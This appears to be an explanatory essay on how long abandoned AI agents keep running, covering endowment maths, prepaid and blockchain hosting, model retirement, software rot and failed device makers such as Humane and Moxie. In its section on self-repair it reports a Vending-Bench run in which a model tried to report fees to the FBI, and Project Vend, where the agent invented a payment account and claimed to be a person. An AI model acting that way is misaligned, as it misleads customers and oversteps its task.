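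A fixed term gives some protection against price rises. When the French host OVHcloud raised prices that spring, its cheapest virtual server went from €5.39 to €7.79 a month. The new prices applied only when a customer's commitment ended, and customers could renew at the old price for up to two years, as ChannelNews' *Cloud : OVH et Hetzner répercutent la flambée des coûts* reported. An absent operator would have missed that offer. In August, OVHcloud announced further rises of up to 87%, and from October some of them also apply to recent machines already in use, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud chief issues customer price warning amid surging hardware costs* (2026).

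### Paying for ever

A fund that earns a return lasts longer, and a large enough one never runs out. Suppose the agent costs C in its first year, that cost falls by a fraction g each year, and the fund earns a return of r after inflation. To pay each bill at the end of its year, the fund must hold C/(1+r) now for the first bill, C(1−g)/(1+r)² for the second, and so on. Each term is (1−g)/(1+r) times the one before it, so the infinite series adds up to C/(r+g).

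The $5-a-day agent costs $1,825 a year. If that cost stays constant and the money set aside earns 3% a year, it takes about $61,000 to keep the agent running indefinitely. If the cost falls by 20% a year, it takes about $7,900 with the same return.

| Yearly change in running cost | Fund needed at a 3% return | Fund needed at a 1% return |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 40% | $4,200 | $4,500 |
| Falls 20% | $7,900 | $8,700 |
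| Falls 10% | $14,000 | $16,600 |
| No change | $60,800 | $182,500 |
| Rises 2% | $182,500 | No sum is enough |

When costs fall quickly, the return hardly matters, because most of the spending comes in the first few years. But a fund that relies on falling costs could run out if they stop falling. At a constant $1,825 a year, the $7,900 would last less than five years.

Libraries faced this problem earlier with stored data. In *Talk at FAST BoF*, Rosenthal (2014), a digital preservation specialist at Stanford's libraries, explains that the cost of storing a given amount of data on disk had fallen by 30% to 40% a year for three decades. In 2010, Serge Goldstein of Princeton argued that a university could store data forever if it charged double the initial cost. Princeton charged $3,000 a terabyte when shops sold disks for $50 a terabyte, which made Rosenthal suspect that Princeton also doubted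 the argument.

Using his own model and 2012 prices, Rosenthal estimated that the fund for three copies of a terabyte would need to be about $1,000 if prices fell at the historic rate from then on, and twice that if they fell by only 10% a year. Prices had already departed from the historic rate. In late 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed 40% of the world's capacity for making disks. The price per byte almost doubled, and more than two years later it was still far above the old trend.

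Because nobody can know these rates in advance, a fund that is only large enough on average will often run out of money. *Toward an Economic Model of Long-Term Storage* simulated how large a fund must be to have a 98% chance of lasting a century. Open Planets Foundation's *Archival Institutions and the Endowment Model* objects to the idea that storage prices will fall forever, because exponential growth in storage per dollar must eventually level off. Cheaper disks also reduce only part of the cost. *DMP Planning for Big Science Projects* (2012) cites estimates that disks and other media make up between a quarter and a third of the cost of storage.

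Storage prices are rising. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that both hard drives and solid-state drives have doubled in price because AI data centres need so many of them. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* says that hard drives are sold out through 2027, and OVHcloud's chief executive hopes prices will return to normal in 2029. An endowment can cover a few years of high prices if it starts out large enough. If costs double before they resume their fall, the fund has to be about twice as large.

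The size of the fund an agent needs depends most on whether the agent can change models. AI companies mostly make a given level of ability cheaper by releasing new models, so an agent that is set to use one model may pay the same price until the provider retires that model. In that case its g is close to zero, and it needs a fund nearer $61,000 than $7,900.

Some costs may not fall, even for an agent that can switch. Suppose $4.50 of the $5 a day goes to the model and 50 cents to a server, and only the model gets cheaper, by 20% a year. The model then needs a fund of about $7,100 and the server needs about $6,100, so the server takes up nearly half of the endowment even though it is only a tenth of today's spending.

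Somebody also has to invest the money. Model credit and deposits with a host normally earn nothing, so r is zero. If costs don't fall either, any deposit eventually runs out, and the time it lasts is again B/c.

### Deposits that run down

Akash is a marketplace where people rent computing from independent providers and pay through a blockchain. The tenant puts a deposit in escrow, and the provider draws on it over time. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, a lease fixes the price and continues until someone closes it or the escrow runs out. Tenants pay in a credit pegged to the dollar, so a fall in the price of Akash's own token shouldn't shorten a lease. If a lease covered all the costs of the $5-a-day agent, a $1,000 deposit would last 200 days.

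Even attentive tenants have let deposits run out. Akash Network's *Escrow Balance Alerts in Akash Console* describes leases ending unexpectedly when escrow runs out as one of users' main problems. Murty recalls in *Automatic Escrow Top-Up* that in Akash's early days, an application whose escrow ran out "went dark, often without warning". Akash now offers automatic top-ups to customers who pay by credit card, which prevents the mistake but makes the agent depend on a card again.

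A very large deposit would remove the need for a payment card, but the provider can still end the lease. Akash Network lists "planned decommissioning" among the reasons providers close leases. The unspent money then returns to the tenant's wallet. An agent that controls the wallet and knows how to rent another machine could use the money to move. If only a dead operator had access to the wallet, the agent would stop with most of the money unspent.

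On the Internet Computer, a blockchain network that runs programs itself, each program has a balance of "cycles" that it spends on storage, computation and calls to outside web servers. A trillion cycles cost one special drawing right, an International Monetary Fund unit worth roughly $1.40, so the price of cycles doesn't swing with the price of the network's token.

The Internet Computer freezes a program before its money runs out. When the program's balance falls below a set threshold, it stops taking new requests but still handles replies to earlier ones. At zero, according to the Internet Computer's documentation, the network deletes the program's code and data and keeps only its identification number. Adding cycles, the network's payment units, can restart a frozen program but not a deleted one. By contrast, the code of Hu and Fangting's agents stays on Ethereum's ledger however long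 their wallets are empty.

The threshold is a length of time, 30 days by default. A program freezes when its balance would no longer cover that much time at its current rate of charges, which can happen before an automatic top-up goes through. In a forum post, *The cycles is sufficient but frozen in advance*, a developer describes a system that was supposed to add cycles when a program's balance fell below about 1 trillion. The program froze at 0.9 trillion, before the system could add any. Another user suggested that the program had started using more memory, which would raise the balance at which it froze. The developer unfroze it by adding 3 trillion cycles, or about $4. If nobody added cycles, the network would delete a program with the default threshold about a month after it froze.

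Caffeine, a service for building apps on the Internet Computer, monitors its customers' balances and refills them. This makes the balances less likely to run out, but the customers' apps depend on one more company.

### Keeping a program and running it

Storage on the Internet Computer costs about $5 per gibibyte a year, according to RareSkills, which teaches blockchain programming. A 10-megabyte program costs about 5 cents a year to keep, so $5 would store it for a century but would run the agent for only a day. Most of the difference is the cost of the AI model, which a stored program doesn't use until someone runs it.

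The boldest promises of permanence concern storage. Arweave, a network of independently run computers, charges once for a file and promises to keep it indefinitely. Williams, Kedia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Arweave* that the user pays for 20 copies over 200 years at today's cost. The payment goes into an endowment that the network can use to pay the people who store the data.

The endowment consists of Arweave's own tokens, which earn no interest, so r is zero in the formula. If costs fall by 0.5% a year, a permanent fund then needs C/0.005, which is exactly 200 years' cost. Williams and colleagues estimate that costs fell by an average of about 38.5% a year over the past 50 years. If that continued, 2.6 years' cost would be enough, and users paying 200 years' cost would be paying 77 times what is needed.

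They describe this margin as protection against swings in the token's price. If the token permanently lost 90% of its value, the endowment would last 20 years at present costs, and forever only if costs fell by at least 5% a year. Costs have historically fallen much faster than that, so the design looks fairly robust on paper.

Permaweb Journal, which promotes Arweave, reports that the network's endowment had not paid out a single token in nearly seven years, and presents this as a sign of strength. But under the network's rules, the endowment pays only what newly issued tokens and transaction fees don't cover. Its record suggests that those two sources have been sufficient so far, but doesn't show how the network would manage without them. Each participant can also refuse to store particular data, so payment doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep a given file.

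Ethereum has no such fund. *In the Margins* (2026) examines data that people embed in the blockchain for a one-time fee, and finds that one large group of these entries has added 5.3 gigabytes to the blockchain's permanent history. Everyone who runs a full copy of the network bears the continuing cost, which the fee doesn't reflect. The data last as long as those people are willing to bear it.

Other schemes sell storage for a stated time. *ClawXiv* (2026), a design for a research archive, pays for storage with "postage stamps" on a network called Swarm. Anyone can see on a public blockchain when a stamp expires, and a single transaction renews it. Readers could therefore see how long a dead author's files were paid for, which an ordinary host wouldn't tell them.

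An agent's program could survive on any of these networks for decades without running. Files on Arweave are public, so a stored copy couldn't safely include the agent's credentials unless someone encrypted them. A copy without usable credentials is closer to instructions for making an agent than to a dormant agent.

### Hosting sold for life

Companies have also promised to keep servers running indefinitely for a single payment, and several broke the promise within a decade. In 2005, the hosting company Joyent sold accounts for $499 that were to last "as long as we exist". Joyent ended them on 31 October 2012, although it still existed and had raised $85 million that January, as *Joyent ending "Lifetime" hosting accounts* (2012) points out. Its email to customers said the service "has now run its course" (quoted in samnorsk, 2012, *Joyent Drops Lifetime Account Holders*).

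Many of these customers had bought from TextDrive, a host that Joyent had taken over. TextDrive's co-founder, Dean Allen, promised to relaunch it and continue their service, according to *Joyent’s “Lifetime”* (2012). The new company lasted less than a year and a half. *Textdrive to shut down* (Reilly, 2014) relays its notice that it would close on 14 March 2014. A customer who paid $499 in 2005 got about seven years of service from Joyent at roughly $6 a month, which was a reasonable price but no help to anyone who needed the account to outlive them.

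Cloud at Cost, which sold virtual servers for a single payment, later charged customers more for them. *Cloud at Cost Part II* reports a $9 annual maintenance fee in section nine of the company's terms of service. A $9 invoice may only annoy a living customer, but it could shut down an abandoned agent just as a larger one could. The servers were also unreliable. In *More Whinging about CloudAtCost* (2017), a customer describes how all seven of his websites there failed over weeks and months. Some came back after a request to technical support, while others needed somebody to rebuild the server and reinstall the software.

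Lifetime hosting deals seem to fail because they charge too little. LowEndBox, a site about cheap hosting, mentions one-time payments of $40 to $100. If an account costs the host $10 a year, a fund earning 3% a year would need $333 to cover it permanently, assuming the cost stays constant. The host has to make up the difference from other customers. LowEndBox thinks this was the plan at MyW, a small host that closed after five years. Its owner had been paying the shortfall himself until he could no longer afford it.

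Ordinary hosts disappear as well, sometimes with hardly any notice. Toulas reports in *Twenty VPS Service Providers to Shut Down Today Without Explanation* that at least twenty hosts, probably with one owner, gave customers a weekend to save their data before wiping the servers. Nobody would have moved an abandoned agent in time, even if its rent had been paid years in advance.

We can't estimate a failure rate from these stories, because customers write about the accounts they lost and seldom about the ones that still work. But even a fairly dependable seller probably won't honor a prepaid contract for a century. If a company has a 5% chance each year of closing or dropping the product, the contract has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly risk is 1%, the contract has a 37% chance of lasting a century.

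Most abandoned agents would stop long before they had spent a large endowment. In the lifetime model's first example, if unpaid bills can't stop the agent, there is still an 8% chance each month that a lapsed credential or an observant person will, so the agent runs for 12.5 months on average. At $5 a day, it would spend about $1,900 in that time. A deposit of $9,125, enough for five years, would outlast 99% of such agents. The full $61,000 would make a difference only if the agent's credentials, model and software also lasted for decades.

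## Do the model and the software last? Model retirement and software rot

Even an agent with a large endowment relies on an AI model that another company runs and on software that other people wrote. Model providers withdraw old models to free computing capacity for new ones, usually within two years. The rest of the software fails more slowly, through software rot, in which an unchanged program stops working because the services, libraries and rules around it have changed.

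### How long a model stays available

Model retirement is the date a provider stops answering calls to a model, and deprecation is the advance notice. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice, and requests to the retired model then fail with a "not found" error. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews.

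The table shows how long general-purpose text models have lasted from release to retirement. It covers models whose retirement date had passed or was fixed by early December 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic release dates come from endoflife.date, a volunteer-run site that tracks when software loses support. The Google dates come from Google Cloud.

| Provider | Models | Median life | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
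| OpenAI | 21, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 nano | 19 to 20 months | 12 to 44 months |
| Anthropic | 12, from Claude 3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 months | 12 to 25 months |
| Google | 8, from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.0 | 12 months | 12 to 16 months |

The median lifetime of all 41 models is about 16 months. Lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, since Anthropic's six most recent models in the sample last 12 to 14 months, and OpenAI's longest-lasting ones date from 2023. Part of this apparent decline is an artefact, because a model released a year ago can be in the sample only if its provider retires it early. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had no retirement date in November 2026, so with six months' notice it should last at least 17 months.

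In August, Google also removed the earliest retirement date it had listed for its Gemini 2.5 models, October 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation. In September, Google closed the models to new users and promised to keep serving existing users "until further notice". An abandoned agent already using Gemini 2.5 counts as an existing user.

Preview models disappear much sooner. Google's *Gemini deprecations* shows that Gemini 3 Pro Preview lasted less than four months, from November 2025 to March 2026, and the company gave only 11 days' notice.

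An agent rarely runs for the whole of its model's lifetime. If someone sets up an agent four months after the model's release and loses interest six months later, a model that lasts 14 months leaves the abandoned agent four months to run. In the second billing timeline for the bicycle shop, the owner dies in March 2027 and the payments continue until late 2029. Suppose her agent uses Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026 and promises to keep available for at least a year. If the model lasts the median 14 months, Anthropic will retire it in December 2027, about two years before the payments stop.

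These dates apply to the API, which agents normally use. Chat apps drop models earlier. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but did not change the API, where the last versions remain until January 2027. Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the menu of Anthropic's chat app in May. Programs could still call it until 30 November. A model reported as "retired" may therefore still be available to the agents that depend on it.

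Companies that resell a model can also set their own dates. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku in April 2026, but Google Cloud gave existing customers until 23 August, according to *Model deprecations (MaaS)*. Google's own platforms can also differ from each other. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asks why one platform lists no shutdown date for that model while another lists 20 October 2026.

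### Fixed names and names that move

An operator chooses a model by putting its name in the agent's settings. A pinned name, which often includes a date, refers to one version, and the agent fails when the provider retires that version. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer version, so the agent keeps running on a model its operator never tested.

Aliases can greatly extend an agent's life. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the first version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from March 2023, shut down after 18 months, but the alias "gpt-3.5-turbo" kept working for another two years by pointing to newer versions. OpenAI's median in the table slightly overstates how long a model version lasts, because some entries measure the life of an alias.

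A model name without a date can still be retired. Anthropic retired the undated name for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same day as the dated one, and OpenAI will do the same with GPT-5. Other names, such as Google's "gemini-flash-latest", carry over from one generation to the next. Google switched that name to a new model in January 2026 and again in May. Tech Dev Notes reports that Google emails customers two weeks before such a switch only if it could break their programs.

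Even when an agent is set to use a specific model, the provider may switch it to another. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Unattended agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash or 3.5 Flash kept working that day, but with a different model. Microsoft also upgraded many customers' GPT-4o installations in the three weeks before it retired the model on 31 March 2026, according to the tracking site *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.

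Whether an abandoned agent survives the retirement of its model can also depend on whether its platform replaces the model automatically. In *No access to Gemini 3*, alpersoy reports that an agent built on the platform MindStudio had run for weeks before it failed with a "not found" error, because Google had retired its model. MindStudio then moved its customers' agents to Gemini 3.1 automatically. The automation company Make left the change to its customers, warning in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two retired Claude models would fail unless someone chose a replacement.

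A new model changes how the agent behaves even if nothing breaks. Suppose the bicycle shop's instructions let the agent refund up to €40 when a complaint "seems fair". If 200 customers complain in a month and the old model refunds 5% of them an average of €25, the shop pays out €250. If the new model refunds 15% at the same average, the shop pays out €750. A limit written into the program would still hold each refund to €40, but no one is there to notice that the number of refunds has tripled.

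### Changed interfaces

An agent can also lose the interface it uses to call a model while the model is still available. OpenAI gave customers a year's notice before it closed the Assistants API, one of its interfaces for building agents, in August 2026. It scheduled Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents without much programming, to close on 30 November. Google announced a new message format for its Interactions API on 6 May 2026 and scheduled the old one for removal on 8 June, which gave developers 33 days to rewrite their programs.

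Smaller changes can be harder to notice. Many programs set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is. Google deprecated this setting in July 2026. EvoLink, which sells access to AI models, quotes Google as saying that the setting is now ignored and that future models will reject requests containing it. EvoLink considers ignoring the setting more dangerous than rejecting the requests, because every request still appears to succeed. An agent pinned to Gemini 3.5 Flash with its temperature at zero would probably have lost that setting without any error in October, when Google redirected it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

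Anthropic's newer models reject requests that set the temperature to anything other than the default. A program that switches from a retired Claude model to its recommended successor will therefore get a different error if it still sets the temperature to zero.

### Certificates and tokens

A website proves its identity to other computers with a certificate that expires. In 2025, certificate authorities and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum life of a public certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A certificate installed by hand would therefore lapse soon after its operator disappeared. But shorter lives also push people to automate renewal, because few want to renew by hand every six weeks. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, built its service around automatic renewal, so a server that uses it can keep its certificate current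 without an operator. The new limits could therefore lead to more abandoned servers with valid certificates.

The bicycle shop's agent needs a current list of the certificate authorities to trust, but it doesn't need its own certificate because it only makes outgoing calls. When an old certificate behind Let's Encrypt expired in September 2021, many devices with outdated lists could no longer connect to sites that used the service. A server that installs security updates automatically gets new lists for as long as its operating system is supported, which is five years for the standard long-term version of Ubuntu, a common choice for rented servers. After that, the machine keeps running but accumulates unpatched security holes.

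Some access tokens expire on a fixed date. The secrets that let a program log in to Microsoft's business services, for example, last two years at most. Other tokens expire only if nobody uses them. Google cancels certain long-lived tokens after six months without use, and the code-hosting site GitHub removes personal tokens after a year without use. An agent that checks its mail every fifteen minutes never reaches such a limit, so these rules cut off dormant agents but not working ones.

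API keys for AI models usually don't expire, but a provider can withdraw a whole type of key. Google warned in its documentation that the Gemini API would reject older "standard" keys from September 2026, but removed the warning on 26 September, according to Tech Dev Notes. If the API had rejected those keys, every unattended agent using one would have stopped at once.

### How fast software decays

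Several studies have measured how much old code still works. In *A Large-Scale Study About Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) from GitHub and tried to run about 864,000 of them. About 24% ran without an error, and 4% gave the same results as before. In *A Large-Scale Study on Research Code Quality and Execution* (2022), Trisovic and colleagues ran more than 9,000 files of research code written in the language R, and 74% failed. After an automatic clean-up of common faults, 56% still failed.

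Both results are several years old, and they overstate how quickly an abandoned agent would break. The researchers moved each program to a new machine and reinstalled what it needed, and many of the programs had never been complete enough to run elsewhere. An abandoned agent stays on the machine where it last worked, with its libraries already installed. When a programmer withdrew an 11-line JavaScript library called left-pad in March 2016, many developers couldn't build their projects, but programs that already had a copy kept running. The studies are a better guide to an agent whose host wipes the server, or to one that somebody tries to restore from an old backup.

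The web may change even when a program's own files stay the same. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) tested a sample of nearly a million web pages saved between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 38% of the pages saved in 2013 were gone, as were 8% of those saved earlier in 2023. If pages disappear at a constant rate, losing 38% in ten years means losing about 0.4% a month. At that rate, an agent that needed ten such pages would have about a 4% chance each month of losing at least one. Pages that companies maintain for other programs to use probably last longer than the average page, but their owners change them more often.

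If a courier company redesigns its tracking page, a script that looks for the delivery date in a particular place finds nothing, but a model that reads the page can usually find the date. The program that calls the model is still an ordinary script, though, and it fails when a model name or message format changes.

### Programs that keep running

Some software runs for decades. In 2015, WOOD TV reported that a Commodore Amiga computer from the 1980s still controlled the heating and air conditioning in 19 schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. It lasted because it depended on few things outside the school district. It also had an operator. The man who had programmed it as a student still lived nearby, and the district called him when something went wrong.

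An agent can come closer to that independence if it runs its model locally. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, and no company can retire a downloaded copy. The smaller one needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good laptop has but the bicycle shop's €15 server probably doesn't. The model could keep running for as long as the hardware lasted. To do its job, the agent would still need a mailbox, a shop account and a payment account, which other companies provide.

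### Can an agent maintain itself?

Changing to a new model should be one of the easier repairs for an agent. Providers name a replacement for most models, and OpenAI lets programs look up a model's shutdown date. OpenAI also suggests asking its coding agent to move a project to the new model. The bicycle shop's agent reads the mailbox where the notice arrives, so it could keep running if it was able to edit its own settings and did so before the deadline, after which it would have no working model to make the change.

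An operator can avoid that problem with a few lines of code that try a second model whenever the first one fails. But people who abandon agents by accident often haven't planned for such failures.

AI models have had mixed results on more difficult repairs. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud et al., 2025) tested them on Java projects that no longer compiled because a library had changed. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, fixed 78% of the individual errors but completely repaired only 27% of the projects. At that rate, a model would fix all the errors in a project with five independent errors about 29% of the time, so it can fix most errors and still usually leave the program broken. Newer models are much better at programming and would probably do better on this test.

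Models can also fail during long runs without supervision. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made more money on average than a human did in a single comparison run, but every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude treated the business as closed and, when the simulation kept charging the fee, tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

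Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind that simulation, then let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, with people restocking the shelves. *Project Vend* describes how the agent sold goods at a loss, told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and for a day or so claimed to be a person who would make deliveries. These errors did not stop the agent, and a shop that loses money slowly could keep running for months if nobody checked on it.

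OpenAI and Anthropic have since retired all three models, so the results are poor evidence about agents built today. They do show why self-repair is risky without an operator, since any repair can make things worse and nobody is there to undo a bad one. If an agent needs four repairs a year and each has a 5% chance of disabling it permanently (both invented numbers), it has an 81% chance of lasting one year and a 36% chance of lasting five.

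### Stopped, or running badly

For an agent with a pinned model and no fallback, model retirement will probably come before most other kinds of software rot. It stops the agent's work within a year or two, though the program may keep starting up and collecting errors. An agent whose requests are automatically redirected to newer models can last much longer, but it is more likely to end up doing its job badly. Such redirection is already common at Google and on some agent platforms, so the table overstates how strongly model retirement supports the view that abandoned agents soon stop.

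Errors aren't always final, either. In July 2026, customers reported in *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* that Google was rejecting calls to the model as if it had been retired, three months before the listed date. One customer's application was completely offline. Then the calls began to work again. An agent on a timer would have recovered at its next run, unless its program was written to stop after a "not found" error.

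Researchers could test this without waiting years. They could copy a set of working agents, let some edit their own code, and then introduce one fault at a time: a successor model, an expired certificate, a renamed setting, or a redesigned website. For each fault, they would record whether the agent stopped, recovered, or kept running but did its work incorrectly.

Model providers could measure neglect from their own logs. After retiring a model, a provider could check which of the API keys used to call it in its final week were still being used to request it a month later. Each of those keys would belong to a program that had failed on every attempt for 30 days without anyone fixing it or switching it off. The count would miss agents that had moved to a successor model automatically, but it would give the first figure for how many programs keep calling a retired model after everyone responsible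 for them has stopped monitoring them.

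## What happens when the company itself fails? Lessons from connected devices

A provider that retires a model announces a date and usually names a replacement, but a company that runs out of money may do neither. Makers of internet-connected devices have failed often enough to show what happens to products customers still use, and some that failed recently were AI companies.

The comparison with agents is imperfect because a failed device maker's customers can still notice the problem, complain and look for a fix, while an abandoned agent has no operator left to do so. A failing company could be an agent's maker, its operator or both, and the device cases are mainly evidence about makers. The fate of agents a company ran for itself depends more on insolvency law.

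### Devices that stopped working

In September 2013, Revolv began selling a $299 hub that let people control their lights, locks and thermostats from a phone. The hub had its own radio transmitters but also needed Revolv's cloud service. Nest, a sister company of Google, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016, it told owners that their hubs would stop working on 15 May, which Fortune (2016) reported as 75 days' notice. The actual shutdown came on 19 June, according to a letter from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016).

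The FTC's staff thought customers would not have expected this and could not reasonably have avoided the loss. The staff took no action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and partly because Nest was refunding the full price. Nest could afford the refunds because it belonged to one of the richest companies in the world.

Humane sold the AI Pin, a $699 voice assistant that people wore on their clothes. The company hoped to sell 100,000 but sold about 10,000, according to PYMNTS's *Humane, Whose AI Pin Flopped, to Sell Assets to HP*. On 18 February 2025, it gave customers ten days' notice of the shutdown. After 28 February, the pin could no longer make calls or answer questions, though The Decoder (2025) reports that it could still display its battery level. Humane also deleted any data that customers hadn't downloaded.

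A sale can save a company's technology and still end the products that use it. HP paid $116 million for parts of Humane (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). It got the software platform, patents and engineers, but did not keep Humane's AI Pins running. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* raises the question of whether such a buyer should inherit the maker's duties to customers. Under the usual American rule, a buyer that acquires a company's assets rather than the company itself does not take on most of the company's liabilities.

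### Insteon goes dark and comes back

Insteon's light switches, outlets and sensors communicated by radio inside the home. In mid-April 2022, the company's servers went offline without warning. According to Stacey on IoT, a site about connected devices, the switches still worked, but customers could no longer program their hubs or reach them through the app.

Insteon's parent company, Smartlabs, had expected to sell the business in March, but the sale fell through, as Rogerson (2022) reports in *Insteon shuts down leaving smart home users stranded*. Customers learned this several days after the shutdown. Creditors were better informed, because a letter dated 12 April invited them to file claims by 18 September.

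That month, Stacey on IoT doubted that anyone would buy the code and then keep paying for Amazon's servers, updates and skilled staff. But a group of Insteon users bought the assets, and on 7 June the hubs began to work again. The home page still showed the old closure letter that evening. Two days later, the new owners explained that they had restored the hubs before they gained access to the company's website, email service or social media accounts.

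Insteon's customers rescued it because they used its switches every day. A forgotten agent has no such supporters, so Insteon's revival is weak evidence that anyone would rescue one. The order in which Insteon's accounts changed hands is more relevant, because a buyer that gets a failed company's servers first could restart the agents on them before it knows what they do and before customers know who is running them.

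### Moxie

The device most like an AI agent is Moxie, a $799 robot that Embodied made for children aged 5 to 10. It told stories, played games and held open-ended conversations, all of which required a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

Embodied announced in late 2024 that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Its *Closing FAQs* told parents that the robot would probably stop working within days, that there would be no refunds, and that the terms of service allowed the company to end the service without notice. Longreads (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Embodied could no longer pay for the servers.

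Embodied's technical director wrote OpenMoxie, a free program that lets parents keep the robots working by running a replacement server at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* gave 30 January 2025 as the last day the old servers could stay up, about seven weeks after Axios reported the closure. Owners had to install an update before those servers shut down, so a robot left unused through January missed it. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* suggests that many owners may have missed the deadline or found the setup too difficult.

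Later in 2025, a new owner, Moxie Robots, brought Moxie back with a $39 monthly subscription. It estimated that 5% of the old robots could not rejoin because they had missed an update in 2022. Embodied had told parents that their data would pass to any buyer of the company or its services. Moxie Robots says it received none, so the revived robots had no information about the children who had used them. According to Inc. Russia, Moxie Robots has since announced its own closure and told customers to delete their data and switch to OpenMoxie.

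OpenMoxie gives the parent control of the robot's settings, and the robot no longer depends on Embodied or its successor. It normally still calls a commercial AI model through an account that the parent pays for, so it depends on the model's provider and is subject to the provider's deadlines.

### Companies that fail and keep their service running

Bankruptcy doesn't always end a service. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, recently filed for bankruptcy, and its Chinese manufacturer took it over, according to Semafor's *iRobot founder faces Chinese market again*. When it filed, iRobot said it expected no disruption to its app. The manufacturer wanted a working business, unlike HP, which wanted Humane's engineers and patents.

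The chatbot Pi also stayed online after Microsoft hired most of the staff of its maker, Inflection, in March 2024. Inflection kept operating Pi while it turned to business customers, so Pi wasn't abandoned. There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent that kept working after the company operating it had dissolved. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because nobody has a reason to write about an agent that works quietly.

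### Products that go on without updates

*When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of more than 2 million devices still in use after their makers ended support. Nearly 300,000 of them were still running five years after their makers abandoned the app.

Kang and colleagues examined 61,500 Android apps for controlling connected devices. Each had either disappeared from Google's app store by March 2025 or gone about two years without an update. They found that 73.6% contained a software library with a publicly reported security flaw. Among the 1,000 apps with the most installs, 30 were sending data to addresses that no longer worked properly. Someone else may be able to claim such an address and receive the data.

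These numbers don't measure how many makers have failed. About 89% of the apps were counted as abandoned because they were no longer in the store, but a healthy company also removes an app when it releases a replacement. Kang and colleagues also checked 100 apps that their software had classified as device apps and found that 33 were not.

The headline figure of 73.6% is best read as the share of apps with flawed libraries. Kang and colleagues describe it as covering several kinds of risk, including web addresses that are unreachable, have changed owner or appear on a blocklist. But they report at least one such address in every app, which would make the combined figure 100%. A flawed library is dangerous only if the app uses the faulty part in a way that an attacker can reach.

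The paper's main example shows how hard it is to separate abandonment from ordinary carelessness. A smart-home app with more than 5,000 installs received its last update in April 2020. The app contained a library with two flaws rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, although a version that fixed both had been available since July 2019. The maker had therefore released at least the last update without the fix, and its later departure made the flaws permanent.

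An unpatched agent could be more dangerous than an unpatched smart light bulb because it holds credentials and reads messages from strangers, some of whom may try to give it instructions.

### Where an agent's parts sit

The device cases differ mainly in what ran on the maker's servers. Humane's pin and Moxie needed those servers for nearly everything, while Insteon's switches needed them only for remote control and programming. Agents also differ in where their model, memory and controls are hosted.

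| Arrangement | Model | Memory | Controls | If the agent's maker fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant on the maker's website | Maker, or a provider the maker pays | Maker | Maker | It stops when the maker's servers do |
| Agent in the customer's cloud account, managed from the maker's website | Provider the customer pays | Customer | Maker | It may continue on its last instructions |
| Open-source agent on a rented server | Provider the operator pays | Operator | Operator | It continues without updates |
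| Open-source agent with a local model | Operator | Operator | Operator | It continues without updates until the hardware fails |

The bicycle shop's agent belongs in the third row if it uses a framework such as OpenClaw. If OpenClaw's maintainers all quit tomorrow, the agent would still answer the next email.

Agents in the second row are the most awkward. The stop button disappears when the maker's website goes down, but the agent's schedule and credentials are in the customer's own account, so it keeps running. The customer can still stop it by shutting down the machine or cancelling the agent's credentials, but a company that bought the agent because it had no technical staff may not have anyone who knows how.

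An assistant in the first row stops when its maker fails, but its access to customers' accounts can remain. Suppose 400 customers have let it read their email. Their email providers don't know that the maker has failed, so the access tokens may remain valid until they expire or someone cancels them. A buyer who gets the maker's database with the tokens in it may be able to read those customers' email.

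### Insolvency, step by step

In the cases so far, the customer or operator has survived. Suppose instead that a ten-person American company runs agents that chase unpaid invoices for other businesses. It pays for all the agents through one cloud account. On 1 March, it files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a court-supervised trustee sells what the company owns to pay its creditors.

The trustee gains legal control of the company's property on the day of filing. Getting into the cloud account takes longer, because the host gives access to whoever has the password and perhaps a particular phone. The founders have to cooperate with the trustee, but the one who has the phone may have left the company a year ago. Until the trustee gets in or persuades the host to help, the agents can keep sending reminders.

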